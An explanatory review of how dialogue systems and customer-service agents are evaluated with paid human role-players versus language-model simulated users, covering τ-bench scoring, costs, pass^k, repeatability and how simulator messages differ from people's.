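# Human-played and simulated users in dialogue system evaluation: cost, repeatability and realism

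## What are human-played and simulated users, and why choose between them?

A dialogue system is a program that people use by conversing with it, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Many recent systems are also agents, which can call tools (functions that look up or change records elsewhere) to do things like cancel an order. To evaluate a system, developers need conversations in which someone or something plays the user. They can pay people to do this (human-played users) or have a second language model write the user's messages (simulated users). The language model is cheaper, but it may not lead to the same verdict on the tested system, meaning the chatbot, assistant or agent being evaluated.

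### Why a fixed list of inputs is not enough

Testers can grade a translation program by running it on a fixed list of sentences and comparing the output with reference translations. They can't write a user's side of a conversation in advance, because every message after the first responds to what the system has just written. Suppose a customer, Nora Whitfield, wants to return a kettle and a desk lamp to an online shop. If the shop's chatbot asks for her order number, she replies that she can't find it. If the chatbot says it has found her order for hiking boots, she objects.

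A common workaround is to test the system on recorded conversations. The tester gives it a dialogue up to some point and scores only its next reply. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) point out in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that this ignores the effects of the system's mistakes on the rest of the conversation. If the system makes a mistake that the original speaker didn't, a live user would object and the conversation would change course. In the test, the next turn starts from the recording again, as if the mistake had not happened. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* that the method hides earlier errors, so scores for single turns don't reflect how the whole system performs. The method is still widely used, and according to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender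 Systems* (2025), it is the main automatic way to test chatbots that recommend films or products.

Other tests let the system write all its own replies but set the user's messages in advance. MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, works this way, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticizes its conversations as unnatural and shallow. A follow-up question written in advance has to make sense after any answer, so it can't engage much with the one the system gives.

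### Who can supply the user's side

Real users come to the system with a need of their own. A company that already runs a service can send some of its visitors to a new version and compare the results, which is called A/B testing. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, report that industry regards this as the most direct and reliable measure of quality. They also note that the tester has little control over the users, that nobody can reproduce the experiment, and that a poor new version may leave customers with a bad impression. Researchers outside such companies mostly have to rely on logs of past conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses 1,000 real conversations selected from two large collections of chatbot dialogues. Each conversation has at least four user turns on a single task. Such logs show how people write when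 they want something, but not how they would answer a new system's questions.

Human-played users are people, usually paid, who are recruited to talk to the system being tested while acting out an assigned task. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants through Prolific, a crowd-work site. Each participant saw a description of a customer and the customer's goal beside a chat window, sent messages one at a time, and typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished. They then completed a survey. The researchers used a language model to screen out conversations where the role-play or the survey answers looked careless.

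Simulated users are programs that write the user's side. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the task as modelling a probability distribution,

P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ),

where uₜ is the user's next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ is whatever the simulator has to go on about the person, such as a goal, a character or a level of expertise. Because Cₜ₋₁ includes the system's latest reply, a simulated user can respond to a mistake, which a recording cannot.

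Real users are usually expected to give the most realistic results, at little extra cost to a company that already has them, but no one can rerun their conversations. Human-played users are expected to be expensive to recruit and only partly repeatable, since people tire and learn, but they let the tester study human behaviour under controlled conditions. Simulated users are expected to be cheap and can be rerun any number of times from the same instructions, but how realistic they are remains an open question.

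### Ecological validity

The technical name for this kind of realism is ecological validity, which is how far a result obtained under test conditions holds in the setting where the system is used. De Vries and colleagues and the systematic review *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) both treat it as a special case of external validity, which concerns whether a finding holds outside the study at all. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had earlier used the term more narrowly, for the statistical correlation between a cue that a person perceives and the thing in the world that the cue relates to. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) gives both definitions as if they were one, but they are different quantities, and dialogue researchers nearly always mean the broad one.

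De Vries and colleagues argue that a sound study begins with people who would benefit from the system and ends with the same people trying it. A crowd worker playing Nora doesn't meet that standard, because the worker owns no kettle and loses nothing if the refund never arrives. The written instructions can also influence the worker's wording. In one collection of booking dialogues, a participant asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", which is close to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing a customer differs from pursuing a real need. So when a study finds that simulated users differ from "humans", it is worth checking whether the humans were also playing a part.

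### Writing the messages and judging the result

Participants in the Prolific study talked to the system and then rated it. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for simulators, between producing the user's turns and judging how the conversation went. A language model can do either without the other. For example, it can play Nora while an ordinary program checks whether the return went through, or it can grade a conversation that a person had.

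The distinction between simulating the user and grading the conversation matters because errors in each have different effects. If the model that grades the conversation is too generous, only the score is wrong, and another judge can regrade the saved conversation. If the simulated Nora is too patient, the tested system never meets the difficulty that an impatient Nora would have caused, and regrading can't fix that.

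### From dialogue acts to prompted language models

Simulated users predate today's language models by about twenty years, and researchers built many of them to train dialogue systems rather than test them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) gave a restaurant-booking system +1 for completing the task, −1 for failing and −0.1 for every additional turn, and tested it after every thousand practice conversations. Hiring people for that much practice would take a lot of time and labour. Existing recordings were also often too few, which *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) gives as the reason for the early interest in simulators.

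The early simulators mostly produced dialogue acts, coded moves such as *inform(item = kettle)*, and left the wording aside. Balog and Zhai trace the line back to Eckert and colleagues, who in 1997 estimated from annotated dialogues how likely each user act was, given the system act just before it:

P(user act | last system act).

This formula leaves out nearly everything the modern one has to the right of the bar. The simulator had no goal and no memory, so a simulated Nora could ask to return a kettle in one turn and a toaster in the next. Later versions ruled out senseless replies, and in 2004 Pietquin added an explicit goal, a count of how often the user had already given each detail, and a chance that the user would give up.

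The most influential design followed in 2007, when Schatzmann and colleagues introduced the agenda-based simulator. It keeps the user's pending moves in a stack, a list in which the top item comes off first. From the top, Nora's stack might hold four moves: say that the kettle is going back, say that the lamp is going back, ask for the refund total, and say goodbye. On each turn the simulator takes one or more moves off the top. If the system makes a mistake, such as mentioning a toaster, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack and uses it next. The simulated user therefore keeps pursuing its goal without following a fixed script. Many authors classify this design as rule-based simulation. Balog and Zhai object that it is a probabilistic framework whose probabilities can come from either hand-written rules or data. That seems right, though hand-written rules were common in practice.

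Neural networks took over parts of user simulation. The simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) chose its moves from an agenda and used a network to phrase them. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) replaced the agenda with a network that read the whole dialogue history. By 2018 some simulators generated their sentences directly. Simulators trained this way needed recorded dialogues from the right domain, often with annotations, so one trained on restaurant dialogues was of no use for a shopping system.

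According to Ni and colleagues, one large language model can now simulate users in many domains, and setting up a simulated user takes a written prompt instead of a training run. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023) is an early example, in which the prompt included a few sample dialogues. These simulators are more fluent but harder to control. Balog and Zhai report that the 2023 simulator sometimes gave up after a breakdown where an agenda-based one would have persisted, invented a dislike of Chinese food that its goal did not mention, and slipped into the role of the assistant. Some researchers have returned to agendas to make simulators more reliable. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, presents an "agenda-driven framework" for reliable user simulation.

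### One τ-bench task, step by step

Much of the evidence comparing simulated users with people comes from a single benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). In it, the tested system plays a customer-service agent and a prompted language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses the benchmark, counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Here is Nora's return, written in the style of the retail tasks.

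The task has two parts, and the tested system sees neither. One part instructs the user to play Nora Whitfield, zip code 60614, who wants to return the kettle and the desk lamp from her last order, with the refund to the credit card she paid with. She wants to know the total, doesn't remember the order number, and is brief. The other part is an answer key. It lists the change a correct conversation makes to the shop's database (one return of both items, refunded to that card) and any facts the customer must hear, here the total of $112.70.

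The tested system gets tools and a policy. The retail version has 15 tools, including ones that find a customer by name and zip code, open an order, and file a return. Seven of the 15 change the database. The policy is a few pages of plain text. It requires the system to identify the customer, even one who volunteers a customer number, and to list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before filing it. Refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The system can file a return only for an order with the status "delivered", and filing one changes the status to "return requested". That last rule is the difficult part of Nora's task, because both items have to go into the same filing and Nora, like most customers, doesn't know this.

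During the conversation, the model playing Nora (a version of GPT-4 in the original experiments) can see its instruction and the messages so far, but not the tool calls. It writes that it would like to return a kettle. The chatbot asks who is writing, gets a name and a zip code, looks up the customer and finds the order. If the chatbot then asks whether anything else should go back, Nora mentions the lamp, and the chatbot can read out both items, the card and the total, wait for a yes and file the return. If it files a return for the kettle alone, the order no longer counts as delivered, and the tool gives an error when Nora brings up the lamp. Yao and colleagues give a real example of this failure, in which an agent built on GPT-4o exchanged a customer's keyboard first and then could not exchange the thermostat from the same order.

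The user's manner also matters. If Nora names both items in her opening message, the hasty system is much more likely to pass. Researchers call this habit front-loading, which means giving most of the relevant information in the first messages instead of when asked. Zhou and colleagues print two conversations from a real retail task, returning an air purifier. The person gave only a name and zip code as identification, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full and courteous sentences, needed three. They chose the pair as an illustration, so it can't show how common the difference is.

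When the model playing Nora issues a stop marker, the conversation ends and a program computes the result:

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one in the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the chatbot's messages contain every required piece of information, which is checked by searching for the text "112.70". A chatbot that forgets the lamp scores 0, as does one that files the return correctly but never states the total. The success rate is the share of conversations that score 1.

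This check works only if the instruction leads to exactly one correct ending. If Nora's instruction left out the credit card, the model might choose a gift card on some runs, and a faultless system would fail. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran a trial with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, fixed whatever was ambiguous and tried again. They later ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. They also note that a chatbot that files the right return without waiting for Nora's yes still scores 1, even though it has broken the policy.

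Either a language model or a person can follow the instruction and type Nora's messages, while the tested system, the database, the check and the calculation stay the same. Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with each kind of user and kept GPT-5.2 as the tested system throughout, so a gap in success rates larger than chance would have to come from the user's side of the conversation.

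## What does each kind of test cost, and how repeatable is it?

A person and a language model can play Nora against the same chatbot with the same answer key, so both kinds of test include the cost of writing the tasks and running the chatbot in each conversation. They differ in the cost of the user, which is wages, fees and lost sessions for people and a model provider's charges for simulators.

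### Paying people

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people judge medical symptoms. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK through Prolific, paid them £2.25 each and collected 2,400 responses:

£2.25 × 1,298 ÷ 2,400 ≈ £1.22 per response.

A quarter of the responses came from a control group whose members used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use at home, so not every response was a conversation with a chatbot.

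The £1.22 also leaves out much of the study's expense and work. Prolific charges researchers a fee on top of participants' pay. A technical fault stopped the chatbots from answering 98 participants, whom the researchers paid and then replaced, which brings the figure to about £1.31. They also replaced 13 people whom a software error had put into two groups, and excluded 493 who started the study but didn't finish. Beforehand, they ran three pilot studies and got approval from a university ethics committee. Data collection took nearly eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024.

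Recruiting can fall short regardless of budget. *Lost in Simulation* tested people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks and aimed for about 40 participants in each group, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. Prolific had limited availability in Nigeria, so the study used snowball sampling there, in which participants bring in people they know.

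Some sessions are also unusable. Zhou and colleagues checked their screening model against 51 sessions that one of the researchers had graded by hand. The model rejected 15, including six the researcher would have kept, and accepted two the researcher would have rejected. Such a strict filter keeps the data fairly clean but discards usable sessions that someone has already paid for.

Experts cost even more. Seven doctors, with an average of 24 years in practice, worked on the ten medical scenarios. Three revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, and the other four listed the plausible diagnoses. Simulated tests need this work too. Bean and colleagues used the same scenarios and answers in 300 conversations with simulated patients. Human-played tests add expert costs only when the users themselves must be specialists, for example when a developer wants doctors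 to try a clinical assistant or teachers to try a lesson planner.

### Paying for simulated users

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A simulator rereads its instruction and the whole conversation on every turn before it writes a sentence or two, so it reads far more than it writes. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) ran seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family. One simulator, Google's Gemma 31B, read about 43,700 tokens per conversation and wrote 461.

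In the original τ-bench experiments, the GPT-4 simulator cost $0.23 per retail task and the GPT-4o agent cost $0.38, or $0.61 together. Yao and colleagues say that running every task once costs around $200, but 115 tasks at $0.61 come to about $70. The $200 probably refers to three trials per task, the minimum behind their main results, which would cost $210.

By August 2026, running the simulated user cost from $0.0063 per conversation with GPT-4.1-mini to $0.1841 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Jain and Sandhu. Gemma 31B cost $0.0175. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports the cost of running the tested system, for 13 of its 16 agents, on 555 business tasks such as refunds and rebookings, at September 2026 list prices. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $16.12 for all 555 tasks, or 2.9 cents per task, and Claude Opus 5 cost $191, or 34 cents per task.

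Gemma 31B as the user and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent would therefore cost about 4.7 cents per conversation, a thirteenth of the 2024 price, and one pass through the 115 retail tasks would cost about $5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 5 would cost about 53 cents, only slightly less than in 2024. Both estimates are rough. The agents in CRM-Agent-Bench see only a few tools at a time, while the τ-bench agent has the whole policy and every tool description in its context throughout, so its real cost would probably be higher. But Banerjee and colleagues ignored the discounts that providers give for text a model has recently read, which would lower it.

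A dearer simulator isn't necessarily a better one. Jain and Sandhu had a language model check how often each simulator kept to every applicable point of its instructions, such as not volunteering details before the agent asks for them. Gemma 31B managed this in 84.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at ten times the price, in 77.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemma, at 86.4%, for about three times the cost. If a tester threw away every conversation in which the simulator broke an instruction, Gemma's price per usable conversation would rise from 1.75 to about 2.1 cents, plus whatever the checking costs. (These scores measure obedience to the instructions, which is a different thing from resemblance to people.)

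Simulated sessions also fail for technical reasons. In one batch of 3,330 conversations, Banerjee and colleagues had to replace 399 (12%) after errors, many of them on the provider's side. That is a higher rate than in the Oxford fault, which lost 98 participants, but replacing a simulated user takes a few minutes and costs a few cents.

### How many conversations does a comparison need?

Suppose a shop has two chatbots, and one really completes 60% of tasks and the other 70%. A small test could easily rank them the wrong way round. Testers usually plan for 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for the number of conversations per system is

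n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ = 1.96 comes from the 5% and z₂ = 0.84 from the 80%. The part in square brackets measures how much the results of single conversations vary. Here

n = 2.80² × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353.

Participants in the four-country study were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or a little over nine minutes each. At that pace, 353 conversations with each of the two chatbots take about 55 hours per chatbot. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 conversations, or 229 hours, per system.

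The table shows the cost of the user's side of 353 conversations. The two human rates are illustrative assumptions: $15 an hour for a crowd worker, plus a platform fee of a third of that pay, and $100 an hour for a specialist.

| Who plays the user | Per conversation | 353 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $15.63 | $5,516 |
| Crowd worker | $3.13 | $1,103 |
| GPT-4 (2024 price) | $0.23 | $81 |
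| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | $65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | $20 |
| Gemma 31B | $0.0175 | $6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.0063 | $2 |

Crowd workers cost between 17 and 500 times as much as a 2026 simulator, depending on the simulator. If a filter rejected sessions as often as the one Zhou and colleagues calibrated, the tester would need about 500 sessions to keep 353, and the crowd workers' bill would rise to around $1,560. Every row excludes the cost of running the tested system, which would be about $120 with Claude Opus 5 as the agent, more than any of the simulators costs.

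A company can afford $1,100 for a single comparison. The cost gap between human and simulated users matters more when a team tests every new version of a chatbot, and it becomes decisive in training. Jain and Sandhu consider a training run with 64 practice conversations on each of 1,000 tasks. Gemma 31B could play the user in all 64,000 conversations for about $1,100, while people would need 10,000 hours.

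The formula assumes that conversations are independent and that each system gets different tasks, but neither is quite true in practice. Running 353 conversations on 115 tasks means about three attempts at each, which measures performance on those tasks better than performance with customers in general. Giving both systems the same tasks helps, because the comparison then depends only on the tasks where their results differ. In the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 of 555 tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 459. Gemini passed 50 tasks that Claude failed, and Claude passed 45 that Gemini failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68).

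### pass^k: does the system succeed every time?

A success rate of 80% could mean that a chatbot always handles four out of five kinds of request and never the fifth, or that it handles each kind four times out of five. The difference matters to a customer whose refund request succeeds only some of the time. To measure this consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Code generation has a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits programming because someone can run tests and keep the attempt that works.

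If a task has had n runs and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Say the chatbot handled Nora's return correctly in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the success rate would give 0.8³ = 0.51, which is too high on average when there are only a few runs.

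In the original experiments GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of retail attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So GPT-4o must have nearly always succeeded on a fair number of tasks, while its results on others varied from run to run. Newer systems show the same pattern with higher success rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench and passed 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

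The total can also hide variation between rounds. Gemini passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

With a simulated user, pass^k depends on the simulator as well as the tested system. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0 and the simulator's to 1. Much of the variation they measured must therefore have come from the simulated customer, which phrased the request differently each time. They intended this, since real customers also vary their phrasing. But the same chatbot would get a higher pass^8 with a very uniform simulator than with a varied one.

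### What happens when the simulator changes?

*Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the tested agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each figure is the mean of three runs, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.5 points. The 8.9-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though it is also the largest of the six pairwise gaps. It may exist because Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing a customer, but that model was released after τ-bench, and the researchers could not rule out that its training data included the tasks.

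Other tests have found larger effects. Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators with GPT-5.5 as the agent each time. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, compares three versions of Claude as the customer in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives the simulated customers emotions, repeats its main comparison of models with a second simulator. Banerjee and colleagues, however, found very little change in the averages when they compared GPT-6 Luna with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the user for six agents.

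| Source | Tested system | Simulators | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Simulation* | GPT-4o | 4 | 67.0%, 75.9% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 64.4%, 79.6% |
| *Rufus-Air* | GLM-4.5-Air, retail tasks | 3 | 57.0%, 80.7% |
| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 | 55.9%, 77.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 76.6%, 78.6% |

The *Rufus-Air* row shows the largest shift in that report, and the last row shows the largest shift among six agents. For all six, the statistical interval around the change included zero. *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, also reports only a small spread between simulators.

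The choice of simulator affects scores much more in some tests than in others, possibly because a few simulators play the user badly. In Jain and Sandhu's results, the lowest score comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which also followed its instructions least often. Without it, the range shrinks from 15 points to under eight. Two capable simulators that both follow the script may give similar averages, especially where the benchmark tightly controls what the user can write, as CRM-Agent-Bench does. Newer Claude simulators also produced higher scores than older ones in both *Lost in Simulation* and *Rufus-Air*, where Claude Sonnet 5 gave the highest score in all twelve combinations of agent and domain. Scores from 2025 and 2026 may therefore differ because the simulator improved.

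The choice of simulator can also favour some systems over others. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, replacing a Qwen model with GLM-5.2 as the customer raised the score of GLM-5.3, from the same family, from 51.9% to 78.6%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score rose by less, which moved it from just ahead of GLM-5.3 to just behind it. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models respond to upset people, used two models as simulators, and each gave itself a higher score than the other simulator gave it. With those two models removed, the simulators' rankings of the remaining models agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

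Averages also hide changes in the verdicts on individual tasks. When Banerjee and colleagues swapped simulators, 6.6% to 13.5% of these verdicts changed, depending on the agent. But 4.9% to 9.6% changed when they reran the same simulator, so most of the changes were run-to-run variation.

The same caution applies to prompts. *Lost in Simulation* added an instruction to use words like "please" and "thank you" sparingly, and reran 18 tasks five times each. Success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers took as a sign that such estimates are sensitive to the prompt. However, a task's level was its number of successes in five runs. Chance alone would move seven or eight of the 18 tasks if the original success rates were exactly right, and probably more if they weren't, since a task that failed all five runs may still succeed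 occasionally. The result is therefore weak evidence that the prompt had an effect. In a cleaner example, *BizAgentBench* revised a prompt to spell out when the customer should act and when to hand back control, which cut violations of the test's protocol from 4 of 50 tasks to none.

### What prevents an exact repeat?

Rerunning a simulated user from the same instructions doesn't produce the same conversations, because the model picks its words partly at random. Jain and Sandhu ran all seven simulators at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 makes the output much more consistent, but it would defeat the purpose of pass^k and can give the tester the same customer 300 times.

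A tester can therefore hope to reproduce only the average, within a margin that depends heavily on the number of tasks. Over three rounds of 555 tasks, the 16 agents in CRM-Agent-Bench had standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.1 points. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of τ-bench with separate airline, retail and telecom results, reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 9.2 points over three trials, and a reader can learn very little from a single run at the upper end of that range.

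Hosted models pose a harder problem, because the company that runs a model can withdraw it, and saved prompts and settings are then not enough to repeat the test. *Lost in Simulation* considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its experiments but couldn't use it, because the model was no longer available after October 2025. It used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o instead, which predates τ-bench and so can't have trained on it. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since a tester can keep a copy of the files. Jain and Sandhu used them for three of their seven simulators.

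Small details of the setup also affect repeatability. Jain and Sandhu meant to compare simulators under sensible settings, but they report that their software did not pass on the option that lets Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at length before it writes, so the model ran without it. A paper that said only "we used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the user" would leave the next team to guess whether that option was on. Prices also change, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure above uses an introductory rate that ends on 31 December 2026.

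### How much do groups of people differ?

Repeating a test with human participants requires new people, because the original ones remember the tasks. Someone who has already returned Nora's kettle, for example, knows that the lamp has to go into the same filing. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. They compared the groups by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap in success rate across levels of task difficulty. The ECE between groups was 0.081, or about eight percentage points.

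Most of that disagreement may be due to chance. If the 165 tasks fell evenly into the five difficulty levels, each level would have 33 conversations per group. Two success rates near 65%, each from 33 conversations, differ by about nine points on average even when the groups have the same underlying success rate. So the result doesn't show that batches of crowd workers behave differently, but it does show that a single batch of 165 conversations gives an imprecise estimate, which makes any comparison with a simulator imprecise too.

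Who takes part makes a clearer difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white Americans who described their English as standard, and in 39.4% of attempts by Black Americans who described theirs as African American Vernacular English. This 11-point gap is larger than the effect of changing the simulator in the same study, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 41.0% to 49.2% across the two American groups, India, Kenya and Nigeria, though the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Repeating a human test with a different mix of participants could therefore give a different result even if both tests were run correctly, so reports of human tests should say who took part.

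### Repeatable and correct

Repeating a test shows how much its result varies from run to run, but not whether the result is right. A simulator that always gives the order number immediately will produce nearly the same success rate every time, and that rate may be wrong every time for the same reason. In the Oxford study, all ten simulated attempts at choosing the right kind of care gave the same result in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. The human participants' results were far less consistent.

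A little arithmetic shows what this does to the price comparison. Suppose that a simulator shifts a system's success rate by b, compared with what people would get. The typical error of an estimate from n simulated conversations is then

√(b² + p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Running more simulated conversations reduces the sampling error but not the shift. If the true rate is 60% and the shift is five points, the estimate from 10,000 simulated conversations is still off by about five points. About 96 conversations with people, with no such shift, have a typical error of the same size. They take 15 hours and cost $300 at the rates assumed above. The simulator is still cheaper per conversation, but past a certain point extra conversations barely reduce the total error.

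Changing the simulator can affect a comparison between two systems because it may shift their scores by different amounts. The shifts were nearly equal in CRM-Agent-Bench, but in *τ-Emotion-Bench* the change raised GLM-5.3's score by 26.7 points and that of a smaller model, Tracer-High-8B, by 16.6, widening the gap between them by about ten points.

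## Do simulated users talk and act like people?

A simulator affects a system's success rate only through the messages it writes and its decision to stop. Zhou and colleagues compared those messages with people's in their Prolific study. The 451 participants, all US residents, produced 495 conversations, one from each of the three groups for every τ-bench task. Then 31 language models played the same customers in conversations with the same chatbot, GPT-5.2. Eighteen were proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude, nine were open-weight, and four had been specially trained by their developers to write like users or play characters.

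### Scoring the resemblance

Simple programs searched the user's messages for features in four groups:

- **Communication style (D1)** covers message length, politeness words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry", dashes, the share of messages with three words or fewer, and four other features.
- **Information pattern (D2)** covers how much the user gives away and when. It includes the length of the opening message, the number of identifiers (such as email addresses and order numbers) per message, and the share of the user's words that fall in the first two messages.
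- **Clarification (D3)** covers words of doubt or certainty and several kinds of question.
- **Error reaction (D4)** covers frustration ("ugh"), accusations ("useless") and changes of approach ("instead", "let's try").

For each feature, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's value M with the people's value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

GPT-4o used a politeness word in 49.0% of its messages, and people used one in 15.3% of theirs. The score is 100 times twice the smaller percentage, divided by the sum of the two, so here it is 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 47.6. Equal percentages score 100, and a simulator that never does something people do scores 0. The table applies the same calculation to three other features.

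| Share of messages with | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politeness word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| An expression of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two values. A simulator that hedged in 2% of messages where people hedged in 1% would also get 66.7, so a tiny difference in a rare habit can lower the score as much as a large difference in a common one. In a side experiment on 50 tasks, people asked the chatbot what it meant in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%, which gives a score of about zero. The score also compares averages, so a simulator with half its customers very polite and half rude could match a population in which everyone was mildly polite.

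Each group's score is the average over its features. The User-Sim Index (USI) then averages six numbers:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] ÷ 6,

where ECE is the expected calibration error for success rates and Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) ÷ 6 = 76.0.

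Comparing the three groups of people with one another gives 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. The lowest score was 46.9.

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. To see whether the ranking depended on the chatbot, Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the chatbot instead of GPT-5.2. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been almost tied, swapped places. However, the researchers had no human conversations with the second chatbot, so they still compared these simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

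### Customers who are too polite and too wordy

Simulators differ most from people in style. On this group of features, GPT-4o scored 31.5 and the best simulator, Qwen3-235B, scored 60.8, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. In each of the other three groups of features, the best simulator came within five to nine points of the human score, but a different model was best each time.

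Word lists misclassify some messages. One participant wrote "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", which counts as polite because it contains "sorry". Zhou and colleagues also ran a separately trained classifier of formal writing, which labelled 70% of the simulator's messages formal and 52% of people's. So the difference in style is probably real, even if the exact percentages depend on the lists.

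### Giving the information too early

The air-purifier return took the person five more turns than GPT-4o. When the chatbot asked for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number, the person gave only the name and zip code. GPT-4o gave both and said it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the PayPal refund in a single message.

The user's habits don't explain all of the extra turns, however. The chatbot found GPT-4o's order immediately, but when the person gave the same name and zip code, it ran into an authentication error and had to ask again.

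Across the 50 tasks in the side experiment, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. This measure partly depends on conversation length. If every message were equally long, the first two would hold 67% of the words in a three-turn conversation and 25% in an eight-turn one. A chatbot that resolves a request quickly therefore makes its user look more front-loaded.

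GPT-4o scored a fairly high 84.4 on the information features overall, while groups of people compared with each other scored 97.9. UserLM-8B, a model trained on the user's side of real chatbot conversations, showed the clearest excess, with 4.8 identifiers per message compared with 2.6 for people.

### Doubt and complaint

GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people, even when its instructions left nothing unclear. When it played a customer who wanted to exchange a luggage set for a red one, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed with bad luck. The person given the same task was only slightly tentative. UserLM-8B sounded too certain instead. It used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, against 1.0% for people, and expressed doubt in 3.0%. So simulators don't share a single bias that a tester could correct for.

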